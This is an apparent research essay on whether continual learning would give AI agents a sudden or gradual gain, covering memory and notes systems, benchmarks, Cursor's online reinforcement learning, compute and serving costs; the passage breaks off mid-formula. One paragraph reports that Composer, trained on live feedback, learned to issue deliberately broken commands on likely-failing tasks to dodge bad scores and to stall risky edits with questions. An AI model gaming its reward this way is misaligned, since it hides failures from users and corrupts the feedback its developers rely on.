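Some writers argue that agents fail mostly for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job, and that notes, long context windows and frequent retraining already supply much of what such learning would. If they are right, a model that learns from its work would be a modest upgrade, even if many copies received it on the same day. The sudden and gradual views both assume instead that lasting learning will add a great deal once it works well.

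### Other limits on agents

In his June 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and his own median date for AI transforming the world was also around 2032. But he thought something else held agents back at most useful tasks. Agents writing software on their own could not match a person given three hours. A person learns little about a workplace in that time, so a lack of on-the-job learning explains little of that failure. Greenblatt allowed that this lack might be the main limit on Patel's podcast tools. He guessed that companies rarely tried elaborate continual training on customers' work because they had easier improvements to make first.

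Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought Patel had given up on fixed models too early. He called the model's loss of Patel's writing style between sessions a "Skill Issue", gaming slang for a problem with the player. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach the model the style, Patel could save some good examples and load them at the start of every session. A programmer could leave a comment in the code explaining a hard-won optimisation that Claude Code keeps removing, though Mowshowitz did not know whether that worked yet. He also doubted the saxophone analogy, because a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as many times as necessary, with better instructions and tools each time.

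Eighteen months later, results from agents without on-the-job learning favour Greenblatt on self-contained work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of its Opus 5.5. Fixed-weight models also proved major theorems that year, including VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s.

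But a freelance project comes with a brief and a theorem builds on published mathematics, so neither requires six months of working at a particular company. Scores on company work are lower. Snorkel AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, lists several on the page for its *Continual Learning Bench*. In late November 2026 the best model passed 30.5 percent of Snorkel's insurance underwriting tasks and 25.1 percent of its finance tasks, and the best score for building financial models in spreadsheets was 15.8 percent. These figures don't settle the argument, because a human underwriter who can do such tasks has usually had years of practice, and an agent might fail them because it lacks ability or because it lacks that practice.

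Greenblatt's argument also gets weaker as models get better. Suppose, for simplicity, that an agent succeeds at a job only if it is able enough and knows enough about the workplace, and that these are independent. If it is able enough 30 percent of the time and knows enough 60 percent of the time, it succeeds at 18 percent of jobs. Perfect on-the-job learning would raise that to 30 percent, a gain of 12 points. If better training made it able enough 90 percent of the time, perfect on-the-job learning would raise success from 54 to 90 percent, a gain of 36 points. So a lack of learning could have been a minor problem in 2025 and become a major one since, unless agents were getting workplace knowledge in some other way.

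### Notes, retrieval and compaction

Agents already get some of the benefit of on-the-job learning, mostly by writing down what they learn. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* describes an agent that keeps short notes in its context and, before it stops, writes longer documentation of what it did and learned and saves it to disk. The next instance starts with the short notes in view, for example that the company prefers to communicate in German, and opens the documentation only if the job requires it.

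Coding agents already work roughly like this, with a notes file that loads at the start of each session. When the store grows too large to browse, a retrieval program compares the new job with everything in it and copies the closest matches into the context window. Mem0, a widely used memory tool, automatically extracts facts as the agent works and fetches the most relevant ones at each new step.

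Compaction lets an agent continue a single job that outgrows the context window. As the window fills, the model writes a summary, the scaffold clears the full record, and the agent carries on from the summary. Writing the summary is the same task as writing notes, since in both cases the model compresses what it knows for a reader who will know nothing else. Summaries can leave things out, which is how Patel lost the reason for his optimisation.

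Good notes are hard to write because the model has to tell what it learned on the current job from what it already knew, then guess how a fresh instance will read a terse reminder. Models can practise this, though. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a scheme in which a model finishes a task, writes notes, and is scored on how well new instances perform with those notes, minus a penalty for length. Most of the new tasks, perhaps 89 percent, would resemble the old one. About 10 percent would be quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note, and 1 percent would be exact repeats. The post only sketches this scheme and reports no experiment.

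*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush) describes how the coding company Cursor made summary-writing part of the training of its coding model, Composer, so that the model gets credit for work that continues long after a summary. According to daily.dev, this halved the errors that compaction introduced, compared with a carefully written prompt, and used a fifth of the tokens. On one test, an early version of Composer 2 worked through 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on an unusual type of processor, several times summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000.

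A company can also keep using its agents' written notes when it changes models, which matters because developers replace models every few months. Tablan and colleagues had one model build up a set of lessons, then gave the fixed set to a different model. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent when it read lessons that Claude Sonnet had gathered. Sonnet 5 improved too, from 24.8 to 31.4 percent, by reading Mistral's. The notes may also continue to fit in the context window. The 50-day limit in *Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes 10,000 tokens of new notes a day, and an agent that needed only 1,000 would have room for well over a year.

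Stored lessons can also become faulty. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model scored 17 to 38 points lower when it rewrote its general lessons from past attempts bit by bit, as new attempts arrived, than when it drew them from all the attempts at once. An agent at work gains experience gradually, so it has to use the worse method unless it keeps the original records and goes back to them.

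Maintaining an agent's memory store improves results, but the benefit takes time to appear. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) compares agents with and without a learned maintenance procedure over 400 tasks. The procedure lowered results by one point over the first hundred tasks but raised them by eight points over the last hundred, when the agent held fewer lessons but fetched relevant ones more often. Lessons can worsen results outside the setting they came from. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that memory from other kinds of work improved agents' results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, but worsened them on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps.

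### Measuring what agents learn

An agent with notes may do well simply because the model behind it is good. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice through the same sequence of problems. In one run it keeps whatever it has learned. In the other it starts afresh on every problem. The gain on problem *t* is the difference in score:

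gain*ₜ* = score with experience*ₜ* − score without experience*ₜ*

To compare different kinds of work, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement, which is the maximum possible score minus the system's average score without experience. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent.

The benchmark has 301 problems in six sequences: fixing bugs in one codebase, querying a database, forecasting furniture sales, tracking radio transmitters, estimating patients' survival from medical studies, and playing poker against an opponent with fixed bad habits. Every sequence has a hidden regularity that a system can discover only by working through the problems. In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but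 in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems, all with fixed weights. The table gives their main results. "Full context" means the model keeps the whole history in its input, and a notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it goes. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons.

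| How the system kept its experience | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 retrieval | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
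| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepads and the playbook, but on GPT-5.4 Mem0 gained as much as full context, and most of the margins of error overlap. The tests also favor full context because the sequences are short, at most 120 problems, whereas an agent could not keep everything from a year of work in context.

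Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. It learned clearly in sales forecasting and transmitter tracking, but hardly at all in the codebase, medical and poker sequences. In an August 2026 talk, published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa gave examples of failures. One agent forecast too many sales of bed frames in New York, lowered its forecast, was told that it was now too low, and went back to the original number. Another dismissed useful medical data because it wrongly decided that the data came from a different study. Asawa suspects that written memory can make this worse, because a model may trust its earlier notes and find them hard to revise.

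Opus 4.7, the stronger model, gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, though the difference is within the margin of error. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still had the same twelve systems, none newer than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April. The models that now lead on other tests may well do better.

Memory can help only if later work resembles earlier work. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTCL* with two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. They designed one kind so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks would be useful later, and strung tasks together without that guarantee in the other. On the linked sequences, memory designs clearly differed in how well they picked up new things. On the unlinked ones, and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often brought little gain and sometimes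 made agents worse.

Their result helps explain why other 2026 tests disagree. In *SCLATE* (2026), agents worked through 30 simulated workdays, and every memory set-up beat no memory on all ten models. Adding a separate memory product to an agent's built-in notes helped less reliably, lowering the score in 11 of 50 cases. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), by contrast, memory barely helped Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol on a series of energy research tasks. That comparison covered only four tasks, so it is weak evidence on its own.

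*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary employment. More than 50 industry experts wrote 120 series of five linked assignments, covering 89 professional roles. Agents given feedback and a second attempt completed a median of 5.3 percentage points more of the levels, and the best system completed 47.67 percent. A second attempt would help even an agent that learned nothing from the feedback, so the gain from learning was probably smaller than 5.3 points.

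### Weights that change with use

None of the systems in *Continual Learning Bench* changed its weights. Some commercial products already do this, and Cursor has published the most detail. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

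0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model learns to stay quiet unless it thinks a suggestion has at least a one in four chance. This kind of training needs data from the current version of the model, which is why Cursor keeps releasing new ones. A full cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The model usefully reduced unwanted interruptions, but users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

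Cursor later applied the method to Composer, which carries out whole tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into scores, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are small, though many such cycles might add up.

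Training on live feedback also taught Composer some unwanted behaviors. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model issued a broken command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the scoring.

Both products learn general lessons from all their users' work combined. One firm's preferences have little effect among billions of tokens, and Cursor says only that it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. Live training has therefore not yet supplied the kind of learning that Patel wants from an editor. Cursor still relies on training before release for larger improvements. In its announcement, it attributes the gains of Composer 2.5 to more training, harder practice environments and new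 learning methods.

Live training also depends on getting many scores quickly. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that any system that still receives a measurable reward after release should keep learning from it. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching system learns from the results of its own choices and brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft can see within minutes whether a match worked, but an agent that writes a quarterly report may wait days for feedback, which may be vague. Cursor expects the same problem as its agents take on longer tasks, though it also expects feedback on finished work to be clearer.

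Titans and Hope, the two Google designs, would let a model change its weights as it reads, with no separate training cycle. Titans adds a memory module. When the input differs from what the module predicted, a small training step stores the new association, while older ones gradually fade. Ordinary training beforehand teaches the module what is worth storing. Hope extends this to nearly all the weights, dividing them into blocks that change at different speeds, so fast blocks pick up new material and slow ones retain lasting knowledge.

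The most relevant experiment used a partial version of Hope. The researchers replaced some of the fixed parts of Llama 3, an open model, with blocks of this kind and had it learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost Manchu once it was given Kalamang, but with blocks of three different speeds, it kept Manchu almost as well as if it had never seen Kalamang.

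The continual learning methods described in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* were tested on small models and may fail on larger ones. The full Hope model had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on 100 billion tokens, while the largest Titans model had 760 million weights and was trained on 30 billion. The modified Llama was bigger, at 8 billion weights, but its training continued for only another 15 billion tokens. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, about 500 times as many as Hope. The post reports no known use of Titans with more computing, though Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned it as something that future Gemini models could include.

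### How far agents remain from a human learner

Comparisons with people often leave out how much time and money human learning takes. Zvi notes that in many jobs a new employee loses the employer money for years. He also accepts an estimate that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of that learning done on the job. Few companies have put comparable effort into preparing an agent for one role. Patel split his hundred hours among several tools, so some of the gap he saw may reflect how little teaching agents receive.

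*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that agents mostly don't need weight updates. Human working memory holds only around ten things at once, so people have to move knowledge into long-term memory. An agent with a million-token window and documentation it can read in seconds has much less need to do so. The post also argues that adults keep gaining knowledge without becoming more intelligent, and that agents become more intelligent through new releases. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues the opposite case, that learning in context probably recombines ideas a model already has, while changing the weights might let it form new ones.

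The benchmark results don't yet settle which position is right, but they do show that missing information isn't the only problem. The agent forecasting bed frames could see every earlier result and still failed to settle on a number between two wrong guesses, so a better notes file would not have helped. Better reasoning might have, and so might training the model beforehand to learn from feedback, in which case its weights could still stay fixed after deployment. Asawa expects another year or two of easy gains from context and notes, and thinks learning in the weights will matter more after that.

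People keep learning over thousands of tasks, while Asawa's sequences have at most 120 and SCLATE covers 30 simulated workdays. There is also no human score for comparison, though Snorkel is helping to measure how people do on some of the sequences. The best agent captured 25 percent of the possible gain, which would be a third of human learning if a data engineer captured 75 percent. If the engineer captured only 30 percent, agents would already have most of the benefit.

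## What the overhang comparison assumes, and whether there is spare computing power

Agents that rely on notes may be missing much of the benefit of learning. The idea that this benefit is an overhang, ready to be released all at once, comes from an older argument about computer chips and only partly fits agents already in use.

### The original argument

In a 2012 book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that chips kept getting cheaper while the software for humanlike general intelligence proved extremely hard to write. Once somebody wrote it, there would be so much cheap computing power to run it on that copies of the new AI could soon outnumber people. They called this a computing overhang. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it a "hardware overhang" and gave it as one reason AI might quickly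 go from human ability to far beyond it. Another reason he gave was that a machine able to read with understanding could quickly absorb the knowledge people have already put online.

The LessWrong forum's glossary entry *computing overhang* describes a looser situation, in which new algorithms use existing chips far more efficiently than old ones did. Its example is a production planning problem that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But a factor of 43,000 over 15 years averages roughly a doubling every year, so even a very large gain from algorithms can come gradually.

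The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* recommends avoiding the term or defining it at every use, because it has picked up so many meanings. When its author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author's best candidate for a definition is that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly make their largest training runs larger. The argument about deployed agents is closer to the term's original meaning, because it concerns running a better model in many places at once.

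That original argument works only under four conditions. A large stock of chips must already exist. The owners must be leaving the chips idle or be able to switch them cheaply from other work. Software must be the only thing missing. And the software must arrive suddenly and be good enough to use the whole stock, because software that improved in small steps would use up the stock gradually, leaving no spare chips for a sudden gain.

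### Chips that are already busy

AI developers have built up a stock of chips and keep adding to it, but those chips are in use. Muehlhauser and Salamon had in mind machines that owners could switch from other uses to AI. The chips behind today's agents already run some of the best AI that customers can buy, so a new model would have to replace an older one on those chips.

The swap itself is cheap, since the provider only has to load different weights. It does not create any more agents, though. Suppose the chips are full, a learning agent needs (1 + *c*) times as much computing per task as the present one, and each task becomes (1 + *g*) times as valuable. The total value of the work then changes by a factor of

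(1 + *g*) / (1 + *c*).

If learning makes tasks 40 percent more valuable but takes 50 percent more computing, the factor is 0.93, and the provider would lose by giving the new agent to everybody. It would do better to reserve the agent for jobs where learning helps most. If tasks became three times as valuable with the same extra computing, the same chips would produce twice as much value.

A provider could free more chips by taking them from research, but research needs them too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This summary of Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) comes from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

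Some people who worried about AI once argued for advancing it as fast as possible. If the smartest AIs always used a good share of the world's computing power, they reasoned, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of powerful new ones, and society would have time to adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call this a pretty bad argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI. When chips are already busy, it is harder for the number of AIs to leap, but each AI could still become much more capable if a better program can run on the same hardware. A jump from continual learning would have to be mostly a jump in what each AI can do.

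### Why nobody has done it already

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* objects to overhang arguments in general, including the expectation that AI will leap ahead when developers give it more hardware. If extra hardware gave outsized gains, AI Impacts argues, developers would already be using huge amounts of it, because they would not leave such a cheap improvement until the end. A jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly.

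The same reasoning applies to learning on the job. AI companies compete hard, and one whose agents learned like good employees could charge far more for them. If none of them has done it, either learning is expensive, or it adds less than Patel thinks, or nobody knows how to do it yet. Only the last explanation leaves room for a big jump, and it is probably at least partly true. But companies have started using the kinds of learning they know how to do cheaply, and so far the gains have been small, as Cursor's were with Composer.

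AI Impacts also considers the idea that AI will improve suddenly because software is easy to copy. It answers that nearly all software is easy to copy, and that new programs usually replace slightly worse ones. Someone who writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines, but each machine already has a player that is almost as good, and people are in no hurry to switch. Copying may therefore "amplify the effects of existing discontinuities", but AI Impacts finds it hard to see how copying could cause one. It allows that if human-level software appeared today, it might spread fast because it would be so much better than what the chips were running before.

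The number of agents in use multiplies whatever improvement one agent gets. If the first agents that learn are only a little better than agents with good notes, a million of them will each be only a little better. Patel's huge discontinuity needs a big gap between the new agent and the old one, and having many agents already at work cannot create that gap.

AI Impacts' idea of uneven skills gives some support to the condition that only one ingredient is missing. To replace a person completely, a machine must be good enough at everything the task requires, and by the time it gains the last ability it may be far better than people at the others. A self-driving car that is safe in all circumstances might be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when such cars became common. Agents already know more law and medicine than any one professional. If learning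 on the job is the last ability they lack, gaining it would make all of that knowledge usable at once.

But AI Impacts points out that people seldom have to replace a worker all at once. A car can brake automatically for a bicycle while a person drives. Similarly, companies already give agents parts of a job while the staff remember how the office works, so they are already getting some of the value of the agents' knowledge. And if Greenblatt is right about why agents fail, they lack more than on-the-job learning.

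### Access that agents cannot yet use fully

Agents' reserve is mostly their position inside companies. An agent in an accounts department may have a login, access to the ledger, a list of suppliers and somebody who checks its work. It uses these for each task but keeps almost nothing from them afterwards. Its developer may also hold records of old sessions, which a new model might learn from before it starts work.

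This stock fits the comparison better than chips do. A database connection does not wear out, and an agent that learns can use the same login as the agent it replaces, so no one has to divert anything from other work.

Some of the stock can't be used right away, though. Companies granted access for particular tasks, and an agent allowed to read invoices can't automatically approve them. Someone at the company will have to widen its permissions, and will probably want to see it do well first. Customers also have to agree before a developer can train on their records, and Patel expects them to be wary of becoming locked in. So an update could make an agent much more capable on the first day while its employer keeps using it for the same work.

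### Two memories in one model

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* places the unused resource inside each model, in its weights and its context window, the two unconnected memories behind the post's comparison with amnesia. The post argues that both are strong. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates score around 70 percent in their own fields, while leading models score above 90 from the knowledge in their weights. A handful of examples in the context window may be enough to teach a model a new notation or writing style, often about as efficiently as a person would learn it.

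A shortage of spare chips matters much less to this version of the argument, because a laboratory could test it with one copy of a model. If the post is right, a single instance that spends a month in one office should improve a great deal even if no other copy exists, and the number of copies should affect only how many people notice. In the other version, agents with logins at every large company could still gain little from an update if connecting the two memories did not add much.

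The post's author takes seriously the possibility that long context windows, good retrieval and better base models might be enough for practical purposes, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The author still sees promise in moving information from the context window into the weights, and suspects that a way to do this is closer than most people assume.

The route may not be wholly missing. Developers can already train a model on transcripts of its own work, and Cursor does something close to that. They cannot yet do it from a few examples, cheaply, and without damaging other skills. Each of these could improve gradually, so on-the-job learning is less likely to arrive suddenly than the image of two unconnected memories suggests.

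### Three thousand lifetimes

If chips are busy, the amount of computing a learning agent would need matters a lot. Greenblatt's comparison with the human brain is the best-known attempt to estimate it.

The usual method is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain and multiply by the length of a life. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software. The forum post *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* suggests multiplying his estimates by about a billion seconds, or 31 years, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Greenblatt's figure of about 3 × 10²³ is a little lower, equivalent to ten years at 10¹⁵ operations per second or thirty years at a third of that speed.

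The required speed is very uncertain. Carlsmith put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations per second at under 10 percent, which leaves a wide range of lower speeds. At 10¹⁷, well inside that range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how many lifetimes would fit into one training run under each assumption.

| Size of training run | At 3 × 10²³ per lifetime (Greenblatt) | At 10²⁴ per lifetime | At 10²⁶ per lifetime |
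|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 330 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 1,000 | 300 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 3,300 | 1,000 | 10 |

Greenblatt's argument uses the bottom left figure. With that many lifetimes in one run, an AI that learned as well as a human while using only as much computing power as a brain would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He takes this as a reason to think no such learning method is about to appear.

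He expects developers to work around the problem rather than solve it, by building practice environments, using a lot of computing power where feedback is scarce, and having one model learn something that every copy can use. He thinks that in that case AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy, had a similar reason for doubting estimates based on human lifetimes. If a lifetime's worth of computing were enough to train a transformative model, there was a substantial chance that somebody could already have done so with less than the roughly 10²³ operations used for AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. But nobody had trained such a model. The forum post *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*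 quotes this argument and disagrees with it. It assumes that the brain runs a fundamentally different kind of learning algorithm from a deep neural network, and argues that there is no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of data or computing.

This objection has the same gap as the one from AI Impacts. The fact that nobody has used a method that needs little computing power is good evidence against it only if people know the method, and is weak evidence otherwise. Greenblatt has a better case here than Cotra had, because far more people were looking by 2025. Still, his argument shows only that a human-level learner using about as much computing power as a brain would have dramatic effects. It doesn't show whether such a learner is possible, and his confidence that nobody will find one soon is a judgment about research.

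There are some reasons to expect good learning to need a lot of computing power. Larger models learn more from the same data, and the human brain has around 100 trillion connections, many times more than current models have weights. One contributor to the 2026 forum discussion *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that whatever is missing for humanlike learning will need more computing of some form, but admits this may be a failure of imagination. Another notes that people learn mostly from their own attempts, so they can look for information they lack and get feedback on mistakes they actually make. Most of a model's early training is on text that other people wrote. If that difference explains much of the gap between human and model learning, a change of method might close part of it without a larger model.

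Even a cheap and efficient learner would need experience to learn from. A developer can generate programming problems by the million, but having enough computing power for 3,300 lifetimes of learning doesn't provide 3,300 lifetimes of surgery, and only a few hospitals may be willing to supply surgical experience. Each extra lifetime may also help less than the one before. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in experience removed a fifth of the remaining errors, a model with 3,300 lifetimes would still make about 46 percent as many errors as a model with one. That improvement might be very valuable in medicine, but it isn't obviously "vastly superhuman".

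The figures in the left-hand column of the table look too high in light of what the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on December 4, 2026, which was that people overestimate the computing behind Claude. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, points out that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training.

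Using Greenblatt's figure for a lifetime, that is fewer than 330 lifetimes for most Claude models, a tenth of his number. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the same forum, replied that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. He uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, or 1,000 lifetimes. He guesses that the larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷, or 5,000 lifetimes.

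Dividing by ten does little to Greenblatt's argument, because 330 lifetimes is still far more than anyone gets. With the same diminishing returns, the model would make 57 percent as many errors as a one-lifetime model, instead of 46 percent. How Anthropic got strong models from so little computing matters more. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms. Kaplan goes further and thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ operations. So developers have been finding ways for models to learn more from the same computing, which is the improvement Greenblatt says is necessary.

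Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, has fallen in many steps, though much faster in 2026. According to 机器之心's report of the figures in Kaplan's essay, the loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models from mid-2024 to early 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. An unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. Predicting text is not the same as learning a job, so this is only indirect evidence about continual learning, but it does favour a gradual rise.

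The lifetime comparison also assumes that learning happens only once, in a training run that produces one set of weights for every copy to use. A million agents that each had to learn their own workplace separately would need far more computation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a working year of 2,000 hours comes to about 7 × 10²¹ operations. For a million agents that is 7 × 10²⁷, or seven training runs of 10²⁷ every year, although this total includes doing the work as well as learning from it. Brain-like efficiency would let a developer train the first superhuman model with little computation, but a million separate learners would still need a substantial amount.

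### Private weights on shared chips

Separate learning has a second drawback, which comes from how chips serve a model. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. The reading takes about the same time whether the weights serve one request or a thousand, while the arithmetic grows with the number of requests. Providers therefore group requests into batches large enough that the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With a smaller batch, the chip's arithmetic units sit idle much of the time.

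Patel's estimate for DeepSeek V3 puts that balance at more than 2,400 streams of text at once. Below it, the computing that each token takes up rises by a factor of roughly

2,400 / *n*

where *n* is the number of streams that share the same weights. A company with its own weights and 240 streams running would tie up about ten times as much hardware per token as a shared service. For one person with one stream, the formula gives 2,400, but that is too pessimistic. DeepSeek V3 is a sparse model, which uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and a lone request needs to read only those. Scaling 2,400 down by 37/671 gives about 130, in line with Patel's penalty of 100 times or more.

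Whether anyone would pay the penalty for not sharing weights depends on the job. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that companies pay $200,000 or more for one senior engineer. If an agent cost $2,000 a year to run on shared weights, a tenfold penalty would raise that to $20,000, still far less than the engineer's pay if the agent could do the same work. A 130-fold penalty would raise it to $260,000, which is above the $200,000 figure.

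In his August 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that the penalty applies if learning about a company means changing the full weights. It largely disappears if the lessons fit into a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights alone. A neural network stores most of its weights in large grids, and a 10,000 by 10,000 grid holds 100 million numbers. An adapter adds the product of two thin grids, say 10,000 by 50 and 50 by 10,000, which hold one million numbers in total. Every customer can then share the large grid, and the chip applies each customer's adapter on top.

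Nesov expects the first products sold as continual learning to work this way. He argues that few of the methods under discussion need to change every weight, and that those that do would probably work almost as well with adapters. Updating perhaps a hundredth as many weights would let providers keep batching requests much as they do now. They already store a separate cache for each conversation, containing what the model has computed from the text so far, and they could store each customer's adapter in a similar way.

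The saving is only partial. If each adapter is 1 percent of the model's size, adapters for 2,400 customers add up to 24 times the size of the model, and they have to stay in memory or load when a request comes in. If a hundred companies run 24 streams each and each company shares one adapter across its streams, the adapters add up to one extra copy of the model. So even with small updates, firms are easier to serve than individuals.

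Of the two designs from Google, Titans comes closer to meeting Nesov's condition, because it updates only its memory module. Both designs also have to do some learning while they answer, and Titans keeps a running record of how surprising its input has been, which is as large as the memory module. On long jobs, Titans makes up for some of this because its memory stays the same size, while an ordinary model's cache grows with every token it reads.

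These hardware requirements affect whether the gain would be sudden. If useful lessons fit into adapters, a provider could switch learning on for nearly everyone with little extra load on its chips. If they require full private weights, organisations with enough traffic to fill a batch would probably get learning first, which is closer to AI Impacts' alternative to a hardware overhang.

There may be a trade-off between the two. Nesov thinks the version that arrives first, in 2026 or 2027, will amount to a very long context with little loss of quality, and that revenue from it might grow only modestly. He thinks solving what he calls the "first day on the job" problem is a separate task that needs reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things one agent deals with, and he expects that to take longer. In that case the kind of learning that needs little computing power would reach everybody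 and change little, and the kind Patel wants from an editor would come later and might need more.

### What to measure

One experiment would narrow this down a good deal. It would give the same model several months of linked work at one company and compare four versions: one with notes only, one with an adapter of 0.1 percent of the weights, one with an adapter of 1 percent, and one whose weights can all change. It would measure how much each improves over a version that starts afresh every time, and how much computing each uses per finished task, including the learning. The computing used for serving should be measured with the number of streams the company really runs, because a test on an otherwise empty machine would hide the batching penalty.

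*Continual Learning Bench* already has much of the right design, but it would need longer sequences and systems whose weights can change. If the 1 percent adapter produced nearly all the improvement of a full update, the case for a sudden gain across all the agents in use would be much stronger. If most of the improvement required changing all the weights, the gain would probably start with large companies and spread as costs fell.

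The result would still not show how many chips a developer could spare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers. Similar figures from several developers, separating computing used to serve customers from computing used to train new models, would show how much they could redirect if a learning agent suddenly became worth running.

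## Whether the gains exist on day one or build up over time

A developer can give every agent the ability to learn on the same day, but what each agent learns depends on its work and the corrections it gets, and both take time. Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. An editor that met this standard would still be a beginner on the first day. The ability to learn would be a stock gain, present from the start, but most of its value would be a flow gain that builds up over time.

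Whether users would experience the gains as a jump depends on how quickly agents learn and how much they can learn from existing records before the first day.

### A simple learning curve

Suppose an agent starts some distance below the best performance it could reach in a particular workplace, and each day of work closes the same fraction of whatever gap remains. After *t* working days it has closed a share of the original gap equal to

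1 − e^(−*t*/τ)

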